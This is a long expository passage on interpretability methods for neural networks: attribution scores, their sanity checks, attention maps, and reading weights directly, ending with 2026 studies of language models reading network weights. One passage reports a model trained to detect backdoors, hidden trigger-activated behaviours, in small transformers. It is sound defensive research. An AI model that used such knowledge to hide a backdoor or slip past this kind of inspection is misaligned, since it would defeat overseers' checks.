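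IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For f, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½, so x gets a credit of 2 · ½ = 1. With a real network, software approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line.

The method satisfies completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change.

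On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the gradient is (1, −1) in A and (1, 1) in B. Since x1 increases by 1 and x2 stays at 0, the result is (1, 0) for both networks. It supports the claim that the output is 1 higher at (1, 0) than at the baseline and that x1 accounts for the whole difference. That claim is modest, because any method that satisfies completeness and gives no credit to an unchanged feature must return (1, 0) here. The result doesn't show that x2 matters at (1, 0), where raising it slightly would lower both outputs. Similarly, when the baseline for a photograph is a black image, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for object recognition, every black pixel gets a credit of 0, even if the network's answer depends on that pixel being black.

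Like Shapley values, Integrated Gradients has a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path from baseline to input, it is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. But methods that average over several paths, such as Baseline Shapley, can do so too. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of x1 and x2, and the input is (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives x1 the whole credit of 1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. Baseline Shapley gives each feature ½, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions several other sets of axioms that lead to Integrated Gradients, but points out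 that all these proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Integrated Gradients is also still subject to the impossibility theorem, even though it satisfies these axioms.

The axiom of *implementation invariance* limits what these scores can explain. It requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it because training can reach different weights for the same function, depending on where it starts, and they consider it undesirable for the attributions to change as a result. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that without the axiom, attributions may carry information about the network's architecture. Attributions that satisfy the axiom therefore leave out information that somebody would want in order to understand how a network computes its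 answer.

### Relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, which dates from 2015, starts with the output and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units below, and continues down to the input. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule gives unit i in the layer below

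Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ·wₖⱼ ] · Rⱼ

where a is an activation and w a weight. At (0.9, 0.2), A's output is 0.7 and all of it comes from the first hidden unit, which computes 0.9 − 0.2. The rule therefore gives 0.9 to x1 and −0.2 to x2. This is simply the gradient multiplied by the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, cite a proof that the two always coincide in ReLU networks without biases.

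Practitioners often change the rule, for example by passing relevance only to units that made a positive contribution. In A, x1 then gets 0.7 and x2 gets 0. Now consider another network:

- **Network E:** y = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x1)

E has the same output as A whenever neither input is negative, and two more hidden units would make them agree everywhere. At (0.9, 0.2), E's three hidden units contribute 1.4, 0.2 and −0.9. The positive-only rule in the hidden layer assigns the first and third contributions to x1 and the second to x2, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0.2. These scores differ from A's, even though the two networks compute the same function on non-negative inputs.

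This breach of implementation invariance means that relevance propagation responds to what happens inside the network. But its scores also depend on the propagation rule, so they do not reveal the mechanism. A reader given only the scores (0.7, 0) and (0.5, 0.2) could not work out what either network does.

*Guided backpropagation* changes the gradient calculation instead. Whenever the backward pass carries a negative value to a ReLU, the method replaces that value with 0. The resulting pictures are much sharper, but the change can reverse the signs of the gradient. In B at (0.9, 0.2), the second hidden unit subtracts the excess, so it has a negative effect on the output. Guided backpropagation drops this unit's contribution and returns (1, 1), while the true gradient is (−1, −1). The result is in effect the gradient of a network without that unit.

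*Grad-CAM* works on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer and calculates

αₖ = average over positions of ∂S/∂Aᵏ, and map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ )

Each feature map gets one weight, its average gradient for the chosen class, and the final map is bright where feature maps with positive weights are active. The last layer's grid is much coarser than the photograph, so software enlarges the map to fit, and the bright areas look like soft blobs. A blob over a dog's head means that filters which on average favour "dog" responded there. The map doesn't show what those filters respond to, and averaging the gradients hides any filter whose effect depends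 on where in the image it responds.

### Several answers for one input

The following scores all concern the same input, (0.9, 0.2), with (0, 0) as the baseline where a method needs one:

| Method | A: x1, x2 | B: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0.9, −0.2 | −0.9, −0.2 |
| Relevance propagation, positive-only | 0.7, 0 | 0.74, 0.16 |
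| Integrated Gradients | 0.9, −0.2 | 0.74, 0.16 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.7, 0 | 0.8, 0.1 |

In B, the gradient for x1 is negative and its Integrated Gradients score is positive. Both are correct, because raising x1 slightly from 0.9 would lower the output, but increasing it along the whole path from (0, 0) raised the output overall.

Krishna and co-authors, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), measured how often attribution methods disagree. They applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, to models of tabular data, text and images. For each pair of methods, they compared the top-ranked features, their order and their signs. The methods often disagreed. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts at work, and they tended to resolve them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.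 Agreement wouldn't show that the methods are right either, since gradient × input and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on A simply because A's gradient is constant along the line.

### Does the map change when the weights do?

Adebayo and colleagues proposed that if a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should at least change when that learning is destroyed. In their first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heat map with the original. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising, and compared its heat maps with those of a normally trained network. They ran the first test on a large photograph classifier, and both tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

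Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. These maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model. People had found them convincing because edges tend to outline the object.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because both methods multiply by the input, which carries the image's structure into the map. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by pure noise, the images' structure still dominated the product. However, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI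 a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing, and notes that for some others the similarity measures registered a change that was almost invisible to the eye.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had biased the test. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one could both highlight it. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test and highlighted the correct object.

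This shows that the maps guided backpropagation produces sometimes depend on the network's weights. But for ordinary photographs with one central object, a user still couldn't tell from the map whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argued against using the test to rank methods. They proved that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible score, because two noise patterns hardly resemble each other. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which improves their score without making them more accurate. They also showed that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either,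 so an accurate map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. In one network with connections that skip layers, randomising a skipped layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the old ones, so an accurate map should change only a little.

In their own comparison, they covered the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how fast the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation, which do poorly on the randomisation test, clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Several of the researchers had invented relevance propagation. They admit that covering patches has problems too, since it produces unnatural images and the result depends on the covering used. But their theorem about noise doesn't depend on that experiment. They recommend using the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check.

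Researchers still use the test for more than that. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a new image classifier, found that its maps changed, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't support this conclusion, because a map of noise that changed whenever the weights did would also pass.

### Removing the pixels and training again

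If a heat map has found the pixels that matter, removing them should lower the network's accuracy. But accuracy may also fall because the network has never seen photographs full of grey holes. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived but the original network could not use it.

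The *remove and retrain* test removes the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and the test images, trains five new networks from scratch, and measures their accuracy. Lower accuracy counts in favour of the heat map. On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than choosing pixels at random. Squaring many noisy copies of a map before averaging them, or taking their variance, worked far better. Ordinary averaging didn't help. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports that Integrated Gradients performs poorly despite satisfying its axioms.

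This test measures the accuracy of new networks, but the heat map was meant to explain the original one. Suppose two features always have the same value and a network uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first feature all the credit, but if that feature is removed, a new network can learn from the second and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and respond by removing pixels in stages, since accuracy would drop suddenly once all the copies were gone. That helps to find groups of redundant features, but it can't show which copy the original network used.

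The test also favours smooth heat maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, suggested that smoothness was the reason, and closed the gap by smoothing its own maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) studied this effect in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring a heat map uses neither the network nor the image, so it can't add information about the network. Yet in the 2026 workshop version of their paper, blurring improved the test result in 76 of 81 comparisons. In another experiment, on photographs of birds, they removed half of each image at random. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. A rectangle deletes whole parts of the bird, while the gaps left by scattered pixels are easy to fill in from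 neighbouring pixels. This can't fully explain why gradients did worse than random pixels, which are just as scattered, but it means that a better score doesn't necessarily come from a more faithful map.

The tests so far rank the methods differently. In this table the entry for relevance propagation under random weights comes from Binder and colleagues, as does the whole column on covered patches, and the entry for Grad-CAM under retraining comes from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, which used very small images:

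| Method | Random weights | Covered patches | Remove and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Weaker | Worse than random |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Weaker | Worse than random |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails | Stronger | Worse than random |
| Relevance propagation | Scores poorly | Stronger | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | Not tested | Strong |

Song and colleagues still described the choice of measure as contentious in 2026. Tasks like the espresso and the baboon have a known correct answer, which real networks lack, but success on them may not carry over to networks trained on ordinary data. A sensible way to use a heat map is to choose a part of the input with it, then change that part and observe the output. Whether heat maps help people find more faults is a separate question.

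### Attention weights

Language models seem to offer a heat map that needs no extra method. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, an *attention* layer lets each position in a text collect information from other positions. For each position the layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at position i with the key at position j to get a score, and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

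attention(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists. The layer's result at position i is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

The name "attention weights" is misleading, because in the terms used so far they are activations. Training fixes the weights that turn activations into queries, keys and values, but the network computes the attention weights anew for every text. An attention map therefore records one intermediate step on one input.

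An attention map may not show which words mattered to the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on text classifiers that used an older, recurrent design with an attention layer on top. They found that attention weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. When they shuffled the attention weights, or searched for a very different set, while keeping the rest of the network fixed, the output often barely changed.

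This can happen because an attention layer outputs a weighted average. If two positions have the same value, shifting attention between them doesn't change the average. A position whose value is all zeros can receive 90% of the attention and add nothing. In a recurrent network, the activations at each word also contain information about neighbouring words, so attention to a position isn't attention to that word alone.

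Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had set attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real network has to produce them from its fixed weights. So they trained complete alternative networks to give the same predictions with different attention, which worked to some extent, depending on the data. They also forced attention to be equal across all words, and on some datasets the classifier did about as well as before. In those cases attention contributed little to the predictions, so its failure to explain them was not surprising. They then gave the attention weights to a simpler classifier that saw each word without its context. The original network's weights helped this classifier more than the alternative networks' weights did, which suggests that the original weights carried real information about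 the words.

Part of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that finding another attention pattern that gives the same prediction shows only that the first is not the *only* possible explanation. Networks A and B support them on this point, since A still compares even though B gives the same answers on binary inputs by counting. But the shuffling experiments are harder to answer because they concern a single network. If a large change in a network's attention to a word leaves its output the same, the attention weight did not measure how much the output depended on that word.

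Neither paper shows that attention maps are useless. Sawant and Krejčí describe attention as indicating where information may travel, which does not specify what the information is, how the network transforms it or whether the output needs it. An attention map can support the claim that information could travel from one position to another on this input. It can also rule out a direct route between two positions in a layer where the attention between them is close to zero.

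## Reading the weights as they stand

Queries, gradients and attention maps describe a network on particular inputs. The weights are the same for every input, so someone who could read them would also learn how the network handles inputs that nobody has tried. For example, someone reading the weights of the modified network B would find its extra unit even if no test had ever turned it on. But the weights do not show what a network's inputs and outputs stand for, and many different sets of weights compute the same function.

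### Two networks from 1986

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", and had to produce the right relatives. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian or as a grandparent. The 24 person inputs fed a layer of only six units, and Hinton drew each unit's 24 incoming weights as a grid of black and white rectangles.

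The grids were easy to read. One unit separated the English from the Italians, another sorted people by generation, and a third gave the branch of the family. None of the six encoded a person's sex, probably because each relationship word already determines the sex of the answer. Six other units received the relationship, and one of them only predicted the sex of the answer. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, and it got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in another.

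Exactly one person input is on at a time, so the weight from Colin to a unit is everything that Colin contributes to it. The grid is therefore a complete table of the unit's responses to people. A deeper layer's weights would not give such a table. The first unit's weights divide the inputs into two groups of twelve, but identifying those groups as "English" and "Italian" requires Hinton's list of which input stood for whom.

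Hinton also changed the training to make the weights easier to read. He shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, a technique called weight decay, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. He noted that, as a side effect, decay sometimes produces two units that perform the same function with weights half the size, because two half-sized weights have a smaller sum of squares than one full-sized weight.

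In the same year, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, read a complete mechanism from a smaller network. It has six binary inputs in a row and two hidden units, and its output comes on when the pattern is the same forwards and backwards. One hidden unit has these incoming weights:

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

In one hidden unit, weights at mirror-image positions cancel, so a symmetric pattern adds up to 0 and a negative bias keeps the unit off. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one side has a different sum, and only its mirror image can cancel it. The other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed. Any asymmetric pattern therefore turns on one of the two units, which switches off the output. This reading explains the output for all 64 possible inputs,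 so it supports the claim that the explanation is complete as well as a claim about mechanism.

### One score for each input

Most networks don't have such tidy weights, and many users only want to know which inputs matter. In 1991 Garson proposed a percentage for each input, calculated from the weights alone. His formula has at least two versions. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, by Kingston, Maier and Lambert, describes the first. For each hidden unit, we multiply the size of each incoming weight by the size of the unit's outgoing weight, then convert these products into shares that add up to 1. We add each input's shares over all the hidden units and rescale the totals to 100%. The outgoing weight multiplies every product for its unit, so it cancels, as the simplified formula in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient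 Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* shows. A hidden unit that barely affects the output therefore counts as much as any other. The second version, in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, multiplies each share by the size of the outgoing weight, so the weight no longer cancels. The percentages below use the first version, though both give the same result for A and B.

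Olden and Jackson's score, from 2002, keeps the signs. For input i it adds up the products of incoming and outgoing weights over the hidden units h:

Cᵢ = Σₕ wᵢₕ · wₕ

| Network | Input | Products | Olden's score | Garson's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | 1·1 + (−1)·1 | 0 | 50% |
| A | x2 | (−1)·1 + 1·1 | 0 | 50% |
| B | x1 | 1·1 + 1·(−2) | −1 | 50% |
| B | x2 | 1·1 + 1·(−2) | −1 | 50% |

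Garson's score ignores signs, so it can't distinguish A's subtraction from B's addition. Olden's score can, but it gives A's inputs 0 even though changing either input alone changes A's output. The positive and negative routes from x1 cancel in the sum, but they never operate together, because the first hidden unit is on only when x1 is larger and the second only when x2 is larger.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Olden's score is the gradient when every hidden unit is on. B's hidden units are all on only when the inputs total more than one, and A's never are. If the hidden units were linear, the score would be the exact gradient for every input. This fits the observation in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* that contributions in a linear network can be taken directly from its coefficients.

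Even so, Olden's score did well in a test with known answers. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) simulated data with the importance of each variable set in advance, trained networks on the data, and compared the methods that ecologists commonly used. The ranking from Olden's score had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true one, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's score was the most popular but came last. However, the true ranking describes the data, so a score could match it and still describe a particular network badly, as Olden's does for A.

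Kingston and colleagues give an example of a network that predicts well even though its weights seem to show an error. They generated a series in which each value depended on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, plus noise. A network that received only those three values had an error of 0.544, and one that received the last 15 had an error of 0.542. In the second network, the two largest signed sums, both about 3.5, belonged to the values 12 and 13 steps back, which were not directly used to generate the series. Kingston and colleagues conclude that this network had learned the wrong relationship. They may be right, but the sums probably exaggerate how wrong it was. The two networks' predictions were almost identical, which would be unlikely if the second network had a slope of 3.5, since the steepest true slope is 0.6. The difference could arise because hidden units level off at high and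 low values, which the score does not take into account.

Both scores also need a simple architecture. The R package NeuralNetTools computes Garson's score with its *garson* function, which accepts only networks with one hidden layer and one output.

### Rules extracted from weights

A score for each input is a sum over the hidden units, so it doesn't show which weights feed into which unit. Rule extraction keeps that information by describing each unit separately. Suppose a unit has three binary inputs with weights 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 and a bias of −5, and counts as "on" when its sum is positive. Turning it on takes at least two inputs, and any two are enough, so the rule is "on if at least 2 of these 3 inputs are on".

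A unit with 30 inputs has about a billion combinations to check. Towell and Shavlik, in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), avoided checking them all by grouping a unit's similar weights, replacing each weight with its group's average, and dropping the groups that made no difference. They then readjusted the biases and wrote out the rules. Unlike ordinary networks, theirs had begun training from hand-written rules, so the hidden units already had names and the weights tended to fall into groups.

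On binary inputs, this approach distinguishes A from B:

- **Network A:** h1 is on if x1 is on and x2 is off. h2 is on if x2 is on and x1 is off. The output is on if either hidden unit is on.
- **Network B:** h1 is on if at least one input is on. h2 is on if both are. The output is on if h1 is on and h2 is off.

These rules capture the difference between comparing and counting, but they treat every unit as either on or off. At (0.9, 0.2), B's hidden units have activations of 1.1 and 0.1. Both are above 0, so under the rules the output is off, but the network outputs 0.9. TREPAN, which Shavlik later developed with Craven, did not use the weights.

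### Different weights, same function

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. The simplest is to reorder the units of a hidden layer and move each unit's weights with it. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, all of which give the same outputs.

ReLU units allow another change, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). We can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. Network A then becomes

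h1 = ReLU(10·x1 − 10·x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = 0.1·h1 + h2

and its output is the same for every input. Any positive number would work in place of 10.

The size of a single weight in a ReLU network therefore has no meaning by itself. A list of the network's largest weights can change completely while the network's behaviour stays the same, and unit 12 in one trained network has no particular relation to unit 12 in another. Weight decay limits rescaling because it favours the scaling with the smallest sum of squared weights, but it doesn't affect the order of the units.

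The two versions of Garson's score also respond differently to rescaling. For network E from the previous section, y = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x1), both versions give each input 50%. If we rewrite ReLU(x2) as 0.1·ReLU(10·x2), the first version still gives 50% each, but the second gives 65% to x1 and 35% to x2. The second version was meant to account for how much each hidden unit matters, but its result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

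Rescaling doesn't change the ratios or signs of a unit's incoming weights, or the product of an incoming weight and the outgoing weight that follows it. Olden's score is a sum of such products, so rescaling doesn't change it either, but its 0 for A shows that this isn't enough to make a score reliable.

### Curves in photographs

The most detailed early reading of a large network's weights is of InceptionV1, which classifies photographs. *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Voss and co-authors, study ten units in one of its layers that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. In a convolutional network such as this one, the weights between two feature maps form a small grid, and each weight determines how much a feature at one nearby position raises or lowers the next unit's activation.

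Each curve detector has positive weights to simpler, similarly oriented curve detectors in the layer below, at positions along the arc. It has negative weights to those that face the opposite way. Rotating one detector's pattern of weights gives roughly the pattern of another. More than 50,000 weights help detect curves, but this regularity lets a few sentences describe most of what they do.

The researchers tested the description by writing the weights of new curve detectors by hand, without training, and these also responded to curves. This is stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of the grids, although it doesn't prove that the original detectors do nothing else. The researchers also needed evidence beyond the weights, because a weight between two units means little unless you know what the earlier unit detects. They determined that mostly by studying the images that activate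 it.

### The two products that describe an attention head

An attention layer usually contains several *heads*, each with its own queries, keys and values. If xᵢ is the list of activations at position i, the head computes its query as W_Q·xᵢ and its key at position j as W_K·xⱼ. Apart from the division by √d, the score between them is

qᵢ·kⱼ = xᵢᵀ · (W_Qᵀ·W_K) · xⱼ

An attention head's scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through their product. We could multiply W_Q by 10 and divide W_K by 10 without changing any score, so we learn little from either matrix alone. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) therefore analyzes the product, which determines where the head attends. A second product, W_O·W_V, determines what the head adds to the activations when it attends to a position.

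In a very small transformer, multiplying these products by the weights that encode and decode words turns each into a table with a row and a column for every word. The first table gives the attention score between any two words. The second shows how attending to one word changes the output score of another. If the second table has large positive numbers on its diagonal, the head copies words, so attending to "cat" makes the model more likely to predict "cat" as the next word.

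In a deeper model, the activations at a position mix information from many words, so the tables no longer describe everything the head receives. The attention weights also depend on how all the scores at a position compare with one another. The products show what a head would do with a given input, but we still need activations to see which inputs it gets.

### Modular addition

Nanda and co-authors recovered a whole algorithm in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer with about 230,000 weights to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 should give 7. The network does this with trigonometry, in three steps:

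1. It converts each number into positions on circles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way.
2. It combines the two positions into the position of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score made of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency, and chooses the answer with the highest score.

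If c is the right remainder, a + b − c is 0 or 113. The angle is then a whole number of turns, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1. The network therefore needs no separate step to subtract 113.

A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin could be tiny. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the off-by-one answer scores about −2.

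The researchers found the cosine pattern, which isn't visible in any single weight, by using a Fourier transform to break the input weights down into waves of different frequencies. Only a few frequencies were large. The weights from the hidden units to the outputs had the same structure, with about ten important directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The researchers also recorded activations on all 12,769 pairs of numbers and found that the formula in step 3 accounted for about 95% of the variation in the output scores.

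They then tested the account by removing frequencies. Removing the five key frequencies made the network do worse than guessing, while removing all the others made it do better than before. This is good evidence that the network's answers depend on the waves in the account, but weaker evidence about exactly how the hidden units multiply the waves together. Researchers have proposed conflicting readings of networks trained on this task.

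### Layers designed for reading

In a ReLU network, the weights that affect the output depend on which units are on. Pearce and co-authors avoided this problem in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) by using *bilinear* layers, in which each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them. Each output is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which we can write as xᵀ·M·x, where M is a symmetric table of numbers calculated from the weights.

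Standard linear algebra rewrites this as

y = λ₁·(u₁·x)² + λ₂·(u₂·x)² + …

Each u is a pattern across the inputs, and its λ determines how strongly and in which direction that pattern affects the output. The patterns with the largest λ are the natural ones to read first. Here is a small example:

- **Network F:** y = (x1 − x2)·(x1 − x2)

F computes XOR on binary inputs. Its table M has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, which gives a single pattern, (1, −1)/√2, with λ = 2. The pattern shows that F compares its inputs. Three hidden units could compute the same function as x1·x1 + x2·x2 − 2·x1·x2, and M would be the same. M therefore removes the ambiguity from reordering and rescaling the hidden units, but it doesn't show how the computation is divided among them.

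Pearce and co-authors trained bilinear networks on small images, including handwritten digits, and found that the networks classified each digit mostly by a few patterns. Using the weights alone, they also detected overfitting and constructed changes to an image that made the network misclassify it. But the method works only on networks built from bilinear layers. Other researchers train networks to have few nonzero weights, or split the weights of an existing network into simpler parts.

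### Language models that read weights

These readings took experts a long time, so researchers have begun to ask whether language models could do the work. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read transformers with about 2,000. They first asked it to predict a transformer's output from the transformer's weights and an input. When it had to simulate one block in a single pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%, which a classifier could reach while ignoring that block's weights. It reached 99% on new transformers when it did only the multiplications by weights, one at a time, and ordinary code did the rest.

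They then trained a version to answer questions about unusual weights and used it to look for *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, though its training had included none. The chance that it gave a network with a backdoor a higher suspicion score than a clean one was 0.93 for a standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of four kinds, where guessing would give 0.5. At a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. A hand-made statistic did slightly better on the standard kind in the mixture but was close to guessing on two of the others.

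Kabra and colleagues say that their model detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not the mechanism. This fits another of their results, that being able to calculate what a network does was no help overall in finding what was wrong with it. Performance on the mixture fell from 0.81 to 0.73 when they started training from the model that had learned to simulate transformers.

Earlier that year, Takehi and co-authors had reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, could read small networks from their printed weights without special training. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiments in November 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, setting the grading rules before each one. In the first, Claude received the 13,586 weights of a network that took the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory as input and played a game. Claude had no list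 of possible games and could not run the network. It correctly identified Pong and Freeway in all five attempts at each, Breakout in four of five and Ms. Pac-Man in none.

Claude found the bytes with the largest weights and the actions that the output layer favoured, and Kundu confirmed that it had generally picked out the right bytes. It then correctly identified Pong and Breakout by matching those bytes to published maps of where each game stores the ball and the player. It had no map that fitted Ms. Pac-Man. Claude therefore identified the important bytes from the weights, but it named the games largely from prior knowledge, much as "English" and "Italian" came from Hinton's list.

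Kundu's controls support part of the result. Claude correctly identified all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it doesn't simply name a task whenever it is given weights. It also named the game in six of eight attempts after Kundu had reordered the hidden units. This second control is weak, because reordering changes neither the overall size of the weights from an input nor the output biases.

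A further experiment showed how much Claude relies on a network's shape. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and added dummy inputs and outputs so that all four had the same shape. That shape happened to match LunarLander, a well-known task, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. With a second shape, Claude named another benchmark with that shape in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, it noticed the unused inputs and identified the correct task each time.

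Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, used a stronger control on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs whose ten classes have a fixed order. Claude identified the dataset and found that the output weights separated vehicles from animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to other outputs. Claude still found the two groups in their new places, but it named the classes by the standard order, so every class pair it interpreted was wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Most of these results come from single runs. Like Kundu's, they show that Claude can find structure in the weights and that it often guesses what that structure represents.

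The same split appears in the largest networks whose internal structure Kundu asked about. These were three transformers of 7.1 million weights each, one trained on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese in Roman letters. Kundu removed the parts that link activations to characters and let Claude do calculations on the remaining weights. Without being told to, Claude computed the two products for each attention head, and in all 15 runs its list of copying heads included the one Kundu had measured. When asked for the training language, Claude answered "English" all 15 times.

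A stricter test of a description is whether somebody can rebuild the network from it. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude write the weights of small transformers for 13 tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and then describe each network in at most 200 words. New sessions that received only the task and the description rebuilt all 13 with perfect accuracy on the test examples. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many weights as the originals, while sessions without a description produced networks with about 2,000 times as many, so the descriptions clearly conveyed the design. But Claude had written the original networks to be readable, and nobody has shown that 200 words would be enough to rebuild a trained network of useful size.

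Network size is also a practical limit. In Kundu's most compact format, each weight takes about 2.6 tokens, the units of text a language model processes, so a network with a billion weights would take about 2.6 billion tokens. Kabra and colleagues expect their own method of feeding in weights to become impractical beyond a few million weights. To read larger networks, a language model would have to calculate summaries first, as Claude did with the attention heads.

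## Reading single neurons: images, labels and probes

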